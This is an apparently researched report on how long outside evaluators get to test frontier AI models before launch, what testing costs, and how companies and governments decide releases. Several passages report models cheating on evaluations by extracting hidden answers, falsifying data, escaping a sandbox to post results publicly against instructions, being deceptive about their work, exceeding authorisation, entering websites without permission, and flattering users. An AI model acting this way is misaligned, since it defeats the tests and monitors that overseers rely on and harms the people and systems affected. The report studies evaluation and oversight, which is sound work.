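There is no evidence that lack of time was the reason. According to TNW's account of the report, comparable American organisations did get access, so the launch schedule left room for some outside testing. British officials suspected growing protectionism among American AI companies. The US government had imposed temporary export restrictions on an earlier Mythos model in June, which makes a political explanation plausible but doesn't prove it.

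Mythos 5.1 is a case of refused access, and counting it as a testing window of zero days would exaggerate any downward trend. The reports describe a decision by Anthropic, and the Cabinet Office did not mention a lack of capacity in its statement to ITPro, published in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A staff shortage in London is also possible in principle, because the institute was testing Astra at about the same time.

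### What takes the time

Evaluators can build many of their tasks in advance. METR had 170 ready when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Skilled people had already attempted most of them, so METR knew how long those tasks took a person. But tasks stop being useful once models can solve nearly all of them. OpenAI retired two of its hacking tests for that reason before it assessed Astra. New incidents also require new tests, as UK AISI's work on Astra shows.

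Next, the evaluator has to get the model to perform at its best, which researchers call elicitation. A model's score depends on its instructions, its tools and the software that runs it as an agent. Using its own agent software, METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but it estimated less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex software. The two sets of tasks were not identical, but the gap between the results is large enough that a team with time for only one set-up could badly underestimate a model.

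Refusals can also hide a model's ability. Astra scored 63 per cent on one of OpenAI's tests of practical biological knowledge, but would have scored 90 per cent if every refusal had been a correct answer. Evaluators can narrow that range if the developer gives them a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

The tests can also be slow. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra took 29 hours to break into a web browser. Experts then found that this version lacked some of the browser's usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. Two consecutive 29-hour attempts would fill most of a three-day window. An evaluator can run several attempts at once, but only with enough access to the model.

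Testers need many runs to detect rare behaviour. If Astra falsifies data in 0.17 per cent of runs, as Apollo found, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once is 16 per cent in 100 runs and 82 per cent in 1,000. A team limited to 100 runs would most likely have reported no falsification.

Sometimes an evaluator has to start again. METR's dated log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how this can use up a window.

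| November 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4th | METR receives an early checkpoint |
| 7th | It receives another checkpoint |
| 10th | OpenAI answers METR's most important questions about the model |
| 11th | OpenAI confirms that the second checkpoint is final |
| 12th | OpenAI warns that a bug may have affected the results and advises METR to repeat its tests |
| 14th | METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report |

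METR describes this as a two-week evaluation, but everything in its final report dates from after the warning, except for some results it labels as coming from the early checkpoint. It therefore had about two days to produce new results for the preliminary report, and five more before publication. The first week still helped, because METR could learn how the model behaved and prepare its tools.

After the runs, someone has to read what the model did. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had an AI monitor check 385 runs for cheating. The monitor flagged 27, and people confirmed 14 of them. Counting those 14 as failures lowered the time horizon from about 3 hours and 48 minutes to 2 hours and 45 minutes. METR also looked at failed runs of an earlier checkpoint and found seven faulty tasks. Removing those tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours and 28 minutes.

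Reading the transcripts mattered far more for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In some cases it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if runs with cheating are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success, but it considers none of these figures robust. Evaluators who didn't read the transcripts could have counted cheating as success and overstated the model's time horizon more than twentyfold.

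Automation speeds up much of this work. METR's monitor caught 95 per cent of known cases of cheating by other models, so people could focus on the runs it flagged. But they still had to reject nearly half of its warnings and decide what counted as cheating.

### What takes the money

METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens (pieces of text that the model reads or writes) per attempt. If all 385 runs had used the full allowance, they would have used 12.3 billion tokens, which would cost about $25,000 at an assumed average price of $2 per million. Large-scale attacks on a model's safeguards cost more. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for ways around Astra's safeguards took 200,000 hours on a standard AI chip, not counting the models that carried out the attacks. At an assumed $2 per hour, that is $400,000.

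Some testers told Axios that tests of hacking ability are becoming prohibitively expensive as they use more computing power.

Experts add to the cost of testing, since a model's score means little without a human score to compare it with. OpenAI had 12 specialists with doctorates answer the questions in one of its biology tests and 19 scientists answer those in another. Hiring three programmers for a 20-hour software task would cost $6,000 at an assumed $100 an hour each, and METR estimates that some of its tasks take even longer.

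Unpublished software flaws, known as zero-days, may be the most expensive item. A client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular hacking test in which models must find and exploit zero-days. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, says the company would have to pay $50,000 to $100,000 for information about each one and compete with buyers such as the Russian and North Korean governments.

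Published flaws are much cheaper than zero-days, but they may be in a model's training data. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then used a different published one from memory. OpenAI built another test from 22 challenges, all but one based on zero-days. At Canal's prices, an outside evaluator would have paid between $1.05 million and $2.1 million for 21 zero-days, though the price of a flaw depends on the software it affects. Evaluators could also use flaws published after the model's training data ends, as OpenAI did in a third test. This costs much less, but the flaws stop being useful once they are in a newer model's training data.

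One frontier AI company dismissed Canal's concern and suggested letting its model search for new flaws on the open internet. That would save EquiStamp the purchase price but expose other people's systems to the model under test.

### Access on the developer's terms

A usage cap can limit how much testing fits in an access window. If a developer permits 100 million tokens an hour, an evaluator repeating METR's 385 runs at the full allowance would need about five days. If four evaluators shared the connection equally, the same runs would take more than 20 days, longer than most of the windows in the table. The testers who described such shared connections to Axios may therefore have less useful time than their access dates suggest.

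Evaluators need enough access as well as enough time. Apollo couldn't see GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning, so it had to compare how often Astra recognised tests with figures for the older GPT-5.5. UK AISI found that up to 80 per cent of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing in the institute's longest hacking tests. By contrast, METR received GPT-5.6 Sol's full reasoning, a version of the model without the usual safeguards, and information about incidents inside OpenAI. Testers may learn more from a week with this kind of access than from a month of ordinary questions and answers.

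Outside testers can't detect some dangers however long they have with the model. METR worries that developers' attempts to correct bad behaviour may teach models to hide it from monitoring. It says outsiders can't check for this in a traditional pre-release test because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Developers provide all of this voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios. An evaluator who complains too loudly may not get access to the next model. Chan thinks this dependence leads to short windows, limited access and expensive tests.

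METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations but uses access and tokens that the companies provide, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It worked with the developer on 12 of the 15 evaluations it lists. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team.

OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it understood this as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions or tone. But METR acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, and it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

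Evaluators have published unwelcome results despite depending on developers. METR reported GPT-5.6 Sol's record rate of cheating, and UK AISI reported Astra's simulated attacks. It is harder to know what evaluators have withheld, or whether a developer has quietly stopped inviting a critic.

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outsiders could leak trade secrets or reveal weaknesses in a model's safeguards. Longer evaluations also take up staff time and can interfere with the release schedule. The researchers think companies can manage most of these problems with confidentiality agreements, restricted accounts and a dedicated contact person. More time would let evaluators design tests for the particular model, fix faulty ones and repeat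 them, which would help them avoid both false alarms and missed dangers.

### Time to consider the results

A long test does little good if the results arrive just before launch. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard that covers this problem, developed with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Two of its criteria are whether a developer states how long it allowed for interpreting the results before deployment, and whether it describes any notable disagreements about what they meant.

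The standard so far covers tests of chemical and biological abilities, but McCaslin and colleagues say it would be fairly easy to extend. Only five models in the table above have dates that show how much time was left to act. Even these figures are rough, because an evaluator may share urgent findings before its report or continue testing afterwards. Publishing the dates would take a developer almost no effort and, unlike publishing details of dangerous biology, would not help an attacker.

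STREAM measures the quality of reporting rather than of testing. A developer that allowed one hour to consider the results could meet the criterion by saying so. That disclosure would still be useful, because customers and governments could see how short the time was and ask why.

Outside testers need time after they report a fault to check that the developer's fix works. For GPT-5.5, SecureBio finished its tests on 9 April 2026, two weeks before OpenAI released the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which left time to respond to findings about biology. But UK AISI could not verify that the safeguards against hacking worked in the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own campaign with outside testers had confirmed this. Whatever prevented UK AISI from checking, the public had only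 OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

McCaslin and colleagues also warn that time pressure makes errors and misjudgements more likely. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on several health tests 19 days after release because it had set up the tests wrongly. Such a mistake can happen on any schedule, but someone might have caught this one if there had been more time before release.

### Whether test windows have become shorter

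In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation. Fifteen months later, some testers told Axios they were getting far less time than before.

The documented testing periods support part of this account. OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 for up to seven months before release and GPT-4o for about ten weeks. None of the later models in the table has a documented period longer than four weeks. But the early figures cover whole programmes with many experts, while most later ones cover a single organisation's testing, so the drop is probably smaller than it looks.

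Testing time has both risen and fallen since 2024. METR's working time on OpenAI's models rose from six days for o1-preview to at least 15 days for o3, in the same month as the Financial Times report, and to three weeks for GPT-5. It then fell to about two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. These figures are the best comparison available because the tester and the developer are the same throughout.

UK AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, eight days (six of them working days) for Opus 4.5, and three working days for Opus 4.6. If the institute tested only on weekdays, its time fell by about half between the last two models, though three models are too few to establish a trend. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, two months after Opus 4.6, so very short windows had not become universal.

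Missing disclosures could bias the record in either direction. Developers may prefer to publicise long testing windows, while evaluators often mention short ones to explain the limits of their results. Chen found dated windows for only one Google model and for no models from developers other than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol describes METR's access in detail but gives no dates. The testers who spoke to Axios may therefore be right about their own experience, even though the published windows don't show a general decline.

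The models also differ in how much testing they need. An evaluator can reuse most of its work on a minor update, so a shorter window may be reasonable. But that doesn't explain why Apollo had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage, since Astra had crossed a new threshold for hacking. Evaluators can also learn less in a fixed number of days as models improve. METR could place GPT-5 on its existing scale in three weeks, but it could no longer get a reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol from its tasks. A longer window would have given METR more runs on the same tasks, but it also needed harder tasks and better ways to prevent cheating.

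## How AI companies decide when to launch

Outside testers have until the release date to finish, so whoever chooses that date affects how long they can test. AI companies publish rules on who approves a launch, but these rules don't specify who proposes the release date.

OpenAI's plan for its GPT-6.1 Astra model is one of the few documented cases. *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company was aiming for an October debut but called off the release in late September because the model did poorly on alignment tests. OpenAI had therefore picked a target before it knew whether the model was good enough. Setting a target early is understandable because a launch takes preparation, but anyone who then wants more time for testing has to argue for a change of plan.

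### Sign-off at OpenAI

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which risks require which tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or speed up AI research itself. A model at the lower of its two danger levels, High, needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development as well.

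OpenAI staff first run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reads the report and judges whether the model has reached either level. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as laboratory studies or tests by outsiders. If the model is dangerous, the group also reads a Safeguards Report, which covers how the model could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend a release, ask for more evidence or recommend stronger safeguards.

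Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group can't block a launch. The CEO, or someone the CEO chooses, makes the final decision and can do so without the group, which in OpenAI's words cannot "filibuster". OpenAI's leaders also appoint the group's members to one-year terms. Under the framework, only the board of directors, which can reverse decisions, can stop a launch that the CEO wants.

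The framework sets no minimum time for reading the reports. It also calls for the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This may prevent pointless delays, but it means that anyone who thinks the model needs another month has to justify the delay.

The pace of releases affects which tests the group sees. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it was now improving models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up. Experts would still carry out in-depth reviews to check that those tests measured the right things.

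Fixed tests can miss new kinds of failure, as OpenAI found with a model that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an experiment during internal use in which employees told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results publicly on GitHub. Earlier models had given up in the same situation. OpenAI paused internal use, built new tests from the failures, added software that monitors whole sessions, and later restored limited access. The Safety Advisory Group could therefore receive clean test results for a model that will misbehave in use.

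OpenAI added more checkpoints after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now has to pass one safety review before employees may use it for practical work and another before the public may use it. OpenAI acknowledges that this slows its releases.

OpenAI has given some employees more direct power over training than its Safety Advisory Group has over launches. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

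### Sign-off at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the final decision to the CEO and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The officer's duties include approving relevant launches, which seems to mean the officer can stop a launch by refusing approval. The table compares the two companies' rules.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
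|---|---|---|
| **Main evidence** | A Capabilities Report and, for dangerous models, a Safeguards Report | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| **Internal critics** | Safety Advisory Group | Reviewers who did not draft the report |
| **Final decision** | CEO or a delegate | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| **Role of the board** | Can reverse a decision | Learns of the decision afterwards, but must approve the report if the case relies heavily on the risks that rivals pose |
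| **Outside review** | When OpenAI considers it warranted and feasible | Required for the most capable models if the public report omits important information |

Anthropic's Risk Reports don't coincide with launches, so the company may rely on an earlier report when it releases a model. If the new model is significantly more capable, Anthropic has to publicly explain how the model changes the report's analysis.

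Outside reviews may also come too late to affect the decision. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and asks for public comments within 30 days, so the comments could arrive 37 days after the board received a report that the CEO had already approved. Anthropic would like the outside review to finish before the board's in future. According to Anthropic (2026), the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee it, gained the power in April to request such reviews and approve the reviewers.

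Employees at both companies can see some of the evidence. Anthropic shares full Risk Reports with most staff and lets them report violations anonymously. OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. Employees who disagree can complain, but neither company gives ordinary staff a vote.

The people who approve launches may find the evidence increasingly hard to check. According to a University of Cambridge paper cited by PYMNTS, the share of Anthropic's research and development that its own AI systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent in the five months to August 2026. Anthropic's policy recommends very high standards of evidence if AI one day does much of the research behind a risk assessment and is able to manipulate it.

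### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows it to lower its safeguards in response to a competitor. The company wrote in its announcement that it may adjust its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the release has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

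The reasoning is that strict safeguards achieve less once people can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose 100 people want help with a cyberattack. Strict safeguards at OpenAI would let 5 of them get it and looser ones would let 50, so loosening them would help 45 more attackers. But if a rival releases an unprotected model that helps 90 of the 100, only 10 still depend on OpenAI, and loosening its safeguards would help only four or five more.

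Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI. The clause could let one careless company lower everyone's standards. If all developers adopted it, each could lower its standards to just above those of the least careful developer, but no further. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether the overall risk had increased. The requirement to announce any change is the best protection, because outsiders could at least challenge that judgement.

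### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic originally made a stronger promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment, whatever other companies did, if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026.

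Its main reason was that a pause by one company might make the world less safe. If careful companies stopped and others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the best models. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

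Anthropic replaced the promise with commitments that depend on its rivals. The first two rows below cover highly capable models, which Anthropic defines as models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic has committed to |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
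| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | Try hard to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close rival has weak safeguards, or the evidence is unclear | No commitment to delay |

The last row follows from what the policy leaves out, and it describes the race that people fear most. Anthropic also admits that it will often not have enough information to tell which situation applies. In April it clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, so a pause now depends on the judgement of whoever runs the company at the time.

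The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely accuse it of breaking its word, and that some now consider safety commitments by AI companies worthless. Many expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans. They ask why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't keep one.

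Anthropic's argument depends both on rivals being careless and on the world being safer with Anthropic at the frontier. The second claim is hard to verify and convenient for Anthropic to believe. The company conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it withdrew the promise before the promise had required it to pause. But it also made one part of its procedure stricter. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, it must publish its analysis of those rivals and get approval from both the board and the trust.

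In August 2026, OpenAI alone suspended some of its work, while Anthropic maintained that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The pause was short, but it is evidence against the strongest form of Anthropic's argument, that a leading company would lose too much by pausing unless the others did too.

### When good numbers outweighed doubts

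A launch can go wrong for reasons other than deadlines and rivals. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and described the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific launch test for this kind of flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, so the testers had no test result to support their impression. OpenAI launched the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

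More time would not have helped much unless someone had used it to measure what the testers had sensed. User ratings were a poor substitute for that measurement because people often enjoy being agreed with. OpenAI's safety framework didn't help either, because it doesn't cover flattery. The company has since promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even if it can't measure them precisely and the user trials look good.

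NPR reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025) that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments. Previously, human reviewers usually had to approve product changes before launch. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases receive an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet.

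Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep using human experts for new and complex issues. NPR had seen internal documents in which the company considered automating reviews in more sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. These could both be true if Meta classified many individual changes in sensitive areas as low-risk.

The plan could improve review. If people had to look at only 100 of every 1,000 changes, the same reviewers could spend ten times as long on each. That would require Meta to keep its reviewers and the software to send them the right 100 changes. The second condition is doubtful because the software relies on answers from the team that wants to launch. Meta's reviews cover app features, not frontier models, but a questionnaire would create the same conflict of interest in either case.

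### Launches that companies delayed

Companies have also held back models voluntarily, usually while other work or sales continued.

| Case | What the company held back | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | Release of the model's files | ChatGPT and other products | Under a month after the last postponement |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | General release | Use by selected partners | No date given at the time |
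| OpenAI's training pause, summer 2026 | One kind of training for its latest models | Sales and smaller experiments | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Release of the model | Sales of GPT-6 Astra and cheaper models | Replaced after nearly two months |

OpenAI delayed its open-weight model because it would not be able to undo the release. Anyone can download the files of such a model, called its weights, and run it on their own computers. CEO Sam Altman wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*. By contrast, OpenAI could start to withdraw the GPT-4o update within days because that model ran on its own servers. A company can reasonably demand more evidence before an irreversible release. OpenAI also had other models on sale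 while it waited a few more weeks for this one.

#### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but, instead of releasing it to the public, let selected organisations use it to look for security flaws in important software. The model could find and exploit flaws in widely used software that people had missed for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

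Several things probably made it easier for Anthropic to restrict access. It had released Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier, so its customers already had a recent model. Restricted access also gave the partners a chance to repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. And a company can still use a model that it withholds from customers. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of its internal code. A developer that keeps its best model to itself may lose sales but still gain on its rivals in research, so withholding a release doesn't necessarily slow its progress.

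#### The summer pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI paused more of its own work in the summer of 2026. After the Hugging Face incident, it suspended the use of frontier models in its research systems wherever they could run code or use tools with access to the internet. It then decided separately when each kind of work could resume. For two weeks, it also stopped training its latest models with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. The largest planned run of this kind was still on hold in mid-August.

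In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, says teams would have to wait "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements. Teams that hadn't met them would therefore move the date rather than relax the requirements.

OpenAI said the changes brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that monitoring alone adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored activities.

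The company could probably bear this because the pause affected future models, not current sales. It had released GPT-5.6 in June, although at first only to customers the US government had approved (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Carrying on would also have risked another break-in, which could have led to lawsuits, new laws or the loss of major customers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Several safety leaders had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Joshua Achiam, who had led a team on mission alignment. Axios gives no reasons for their departures. If Freedman is right, employees who can't veto a launch still have some power, because the company needs them.

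OpenAI was less strict with GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the cancelled model. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of hacking ability. Its framework required it to halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI introduced stricter controls and paused only the work on Astra that didn't yet meet them. Less than four weeks later, it released the model, with its Critical rating confirmed.

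Under the framework, OpenAI set that standard itself, so it could satisfy the rule by deciding which safeguards were enough. It may have chosen good safeguards, and it had outsiders test the model. But in August it was still rewriting the framework while preparing a launch under it.

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest case of a company giving up a planned launch came on 28 September, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was also more deceptive about what it had done. AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users about its work. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that a model that never oversteps may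 give up at the first obstacle, while a more persistent one may look for a way around the rules.

The cancellation hurt OpenAI much less than it would have hurt a company with a single product. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale since early September, and Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that two more GPT-6 models had followed a week before the cancellation. The day after it, OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which performed similarly to Astra at a much lower price, according to Wheatley (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price*.

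Delaying a launch costs a company only the extra profit the new model would have brought in. Suppose GPT-6.1 Astra would have earned $300 million a month, but customers spent $280 million a month on OpenAI's other models instead. A two-month delay would then cost OpenAI $40 million rather than $600 million. It would cost much more if customers had left for a rival with a better model.

Political pressure also made a delay more attractive. Beaumont (2026) notes in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. OpenAI had just paused training on its most advanced models again, after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without permission. It would have been hard to defend releasing a model that week if it was known to overstep its instructions. The concern may still have been sincere,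 but the company might decide differently under less political pressure.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company was then raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so the cancellation had not deterred investors. The model came out days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. That may have been a coincidence, since nothing public shows how OpenAI chose the date.

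It is also unclear how strict OpenAI's standard was. OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. On the day of the cancellation, UK AISI published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unprompted cyberattacks significantly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Different tests can produce different results. OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra on sale, and it may have rejected GPT-6.1 partly because that model was worse than the one it would have replaced. That is easier to judge than whether a model is safe enough.

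Outside experts welcomed the cancellation but did not want to rely on such decisions. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford asks for independent oversight and a way to find out how the company decided. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, finds the debate strange, since nobody would expect a carmaker to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Freedman thinks the length of future pauses will depend on the market and on how hard companies find it to verify alignment internally.

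### What employees report

Interviews can reveal pressures that a company leaves out of its official documents. Two studies drew on interviews with people who work on responsible AI, a field that covers fairness, privacy and other harms as well as extreme risks. In *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) studied employees who try to bring ethics into product development at technology companies.

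Ali and colleagues found that these employees struggled to get attention because their companies prioritised product launches. Managers rewarded progress on numerical targets, and ethical problems are hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships that employees needed to influence a product. Raising a concern could therefore be personally risky, especially for people from marginalised groups. Rakova and colleagues likewise found that incentives often conflicted with responsible practice and that it was unclear who was accountable for it.

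The GPT-4o decision fits this pattern, since OpenAI gave good user figures more weight than a concern that nobody had measured. But both studies predate the current safety frameworks, and few of the people interviewed would have worked on decisions like the one about GPT-6.1 Astra. The interviews also can't show how often a concern stopped a launch, because people are more likely to remember the arguments they lost than the ones they won.

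More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026 that urged the US government to support an international system that could slow AI development, Axios reports. Signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for coordination to slow the race. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI research scientist, warned that the fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

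The letter is good evidence that many employees believe competition limits what their companies can do about safety. They know far more about these companies than outsiders do, and a slowdown could reduce the value of any shares they own. The letter is weaker evidence about particular launches, because it describes a general pressure and doesn't identify a test that a company cut short or a launch date that it refused to move.

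The letter is also not independent of management. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and the claim that no company can stop alone is useful to an executive who doesn't want to stop. Yet within two months of the letter, OpenAI had paused training and cancelled a major release without waiting for an international agreement. Competitive pressure evidently allowed pauses of a few weeks, at least for a company with other models to sell. No AI company has tested whether it would allow a pause of a year.

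## Rules that set a minimum time for testing

A mandatory minimum testing time would keep careful companies from losing customers to hasty ones, at least among the developers it covered. The European Union has published a recommended minimum testing time, and the United States asks for early access to new models. Several newer proposals would also restrict what developers do with a model before anyone outside the company can use it.

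### Twenty business days in Europe

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to fulfil them. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the code as the default way to show compliance.

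The code's chapter on safety covers models with "systemic risk", by default those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under an appendix that Chen quotes, "at least 20 business days is appropriate" for most such risks and evaluation methods. Because of the words "appropriate" and "most", a developer could argue for less time. AEF-1, a standard for evaluations, also gives 20 business days for substantially new systems.

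Signatories must also have independent outsiders evaluate their models. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists two exemptions. A developer can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or show that it could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption may apply often if evaluators remain scarce.

There is little evidence of compliance. METR's testing window for GPT-5 was just long enough, but most of the documented windows since then have been shorter. The shorter windows don't prove a breach, because the code permits exceptions and a developer's own tests may have run for much longer. The code also requires a safety report before release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, so regulators could ask signatories to include the dates of every evaluation in that report.

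American state laws rely more on documents. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish risk assessments before they release a frontier model, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from 2027. Illinois requires an independent audit every year. A developer could meet any of these requirements after a short test.

### Thirty days in the United States

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks but does not require AI companies to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before general release. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that the order divides testing among several national security bodies, including the National Security Agency, instead of giving CAISI the central role.

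The American and European periods are almost equally long, since 30 calendar days contain about 21 working days. But the US government asks for at most 30 days, while the EU considers at least 20 business days appropriate in most cases. Outsiders can also check little of what happens during the American period. Days after the order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

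### How the US government delayed two models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, about a week after the order. On 12 June, the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from the model, including Anthropic's foreign staff in the US. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals, so it suspended the model for everyone. Customers regained access on 1 July, 19 days later.

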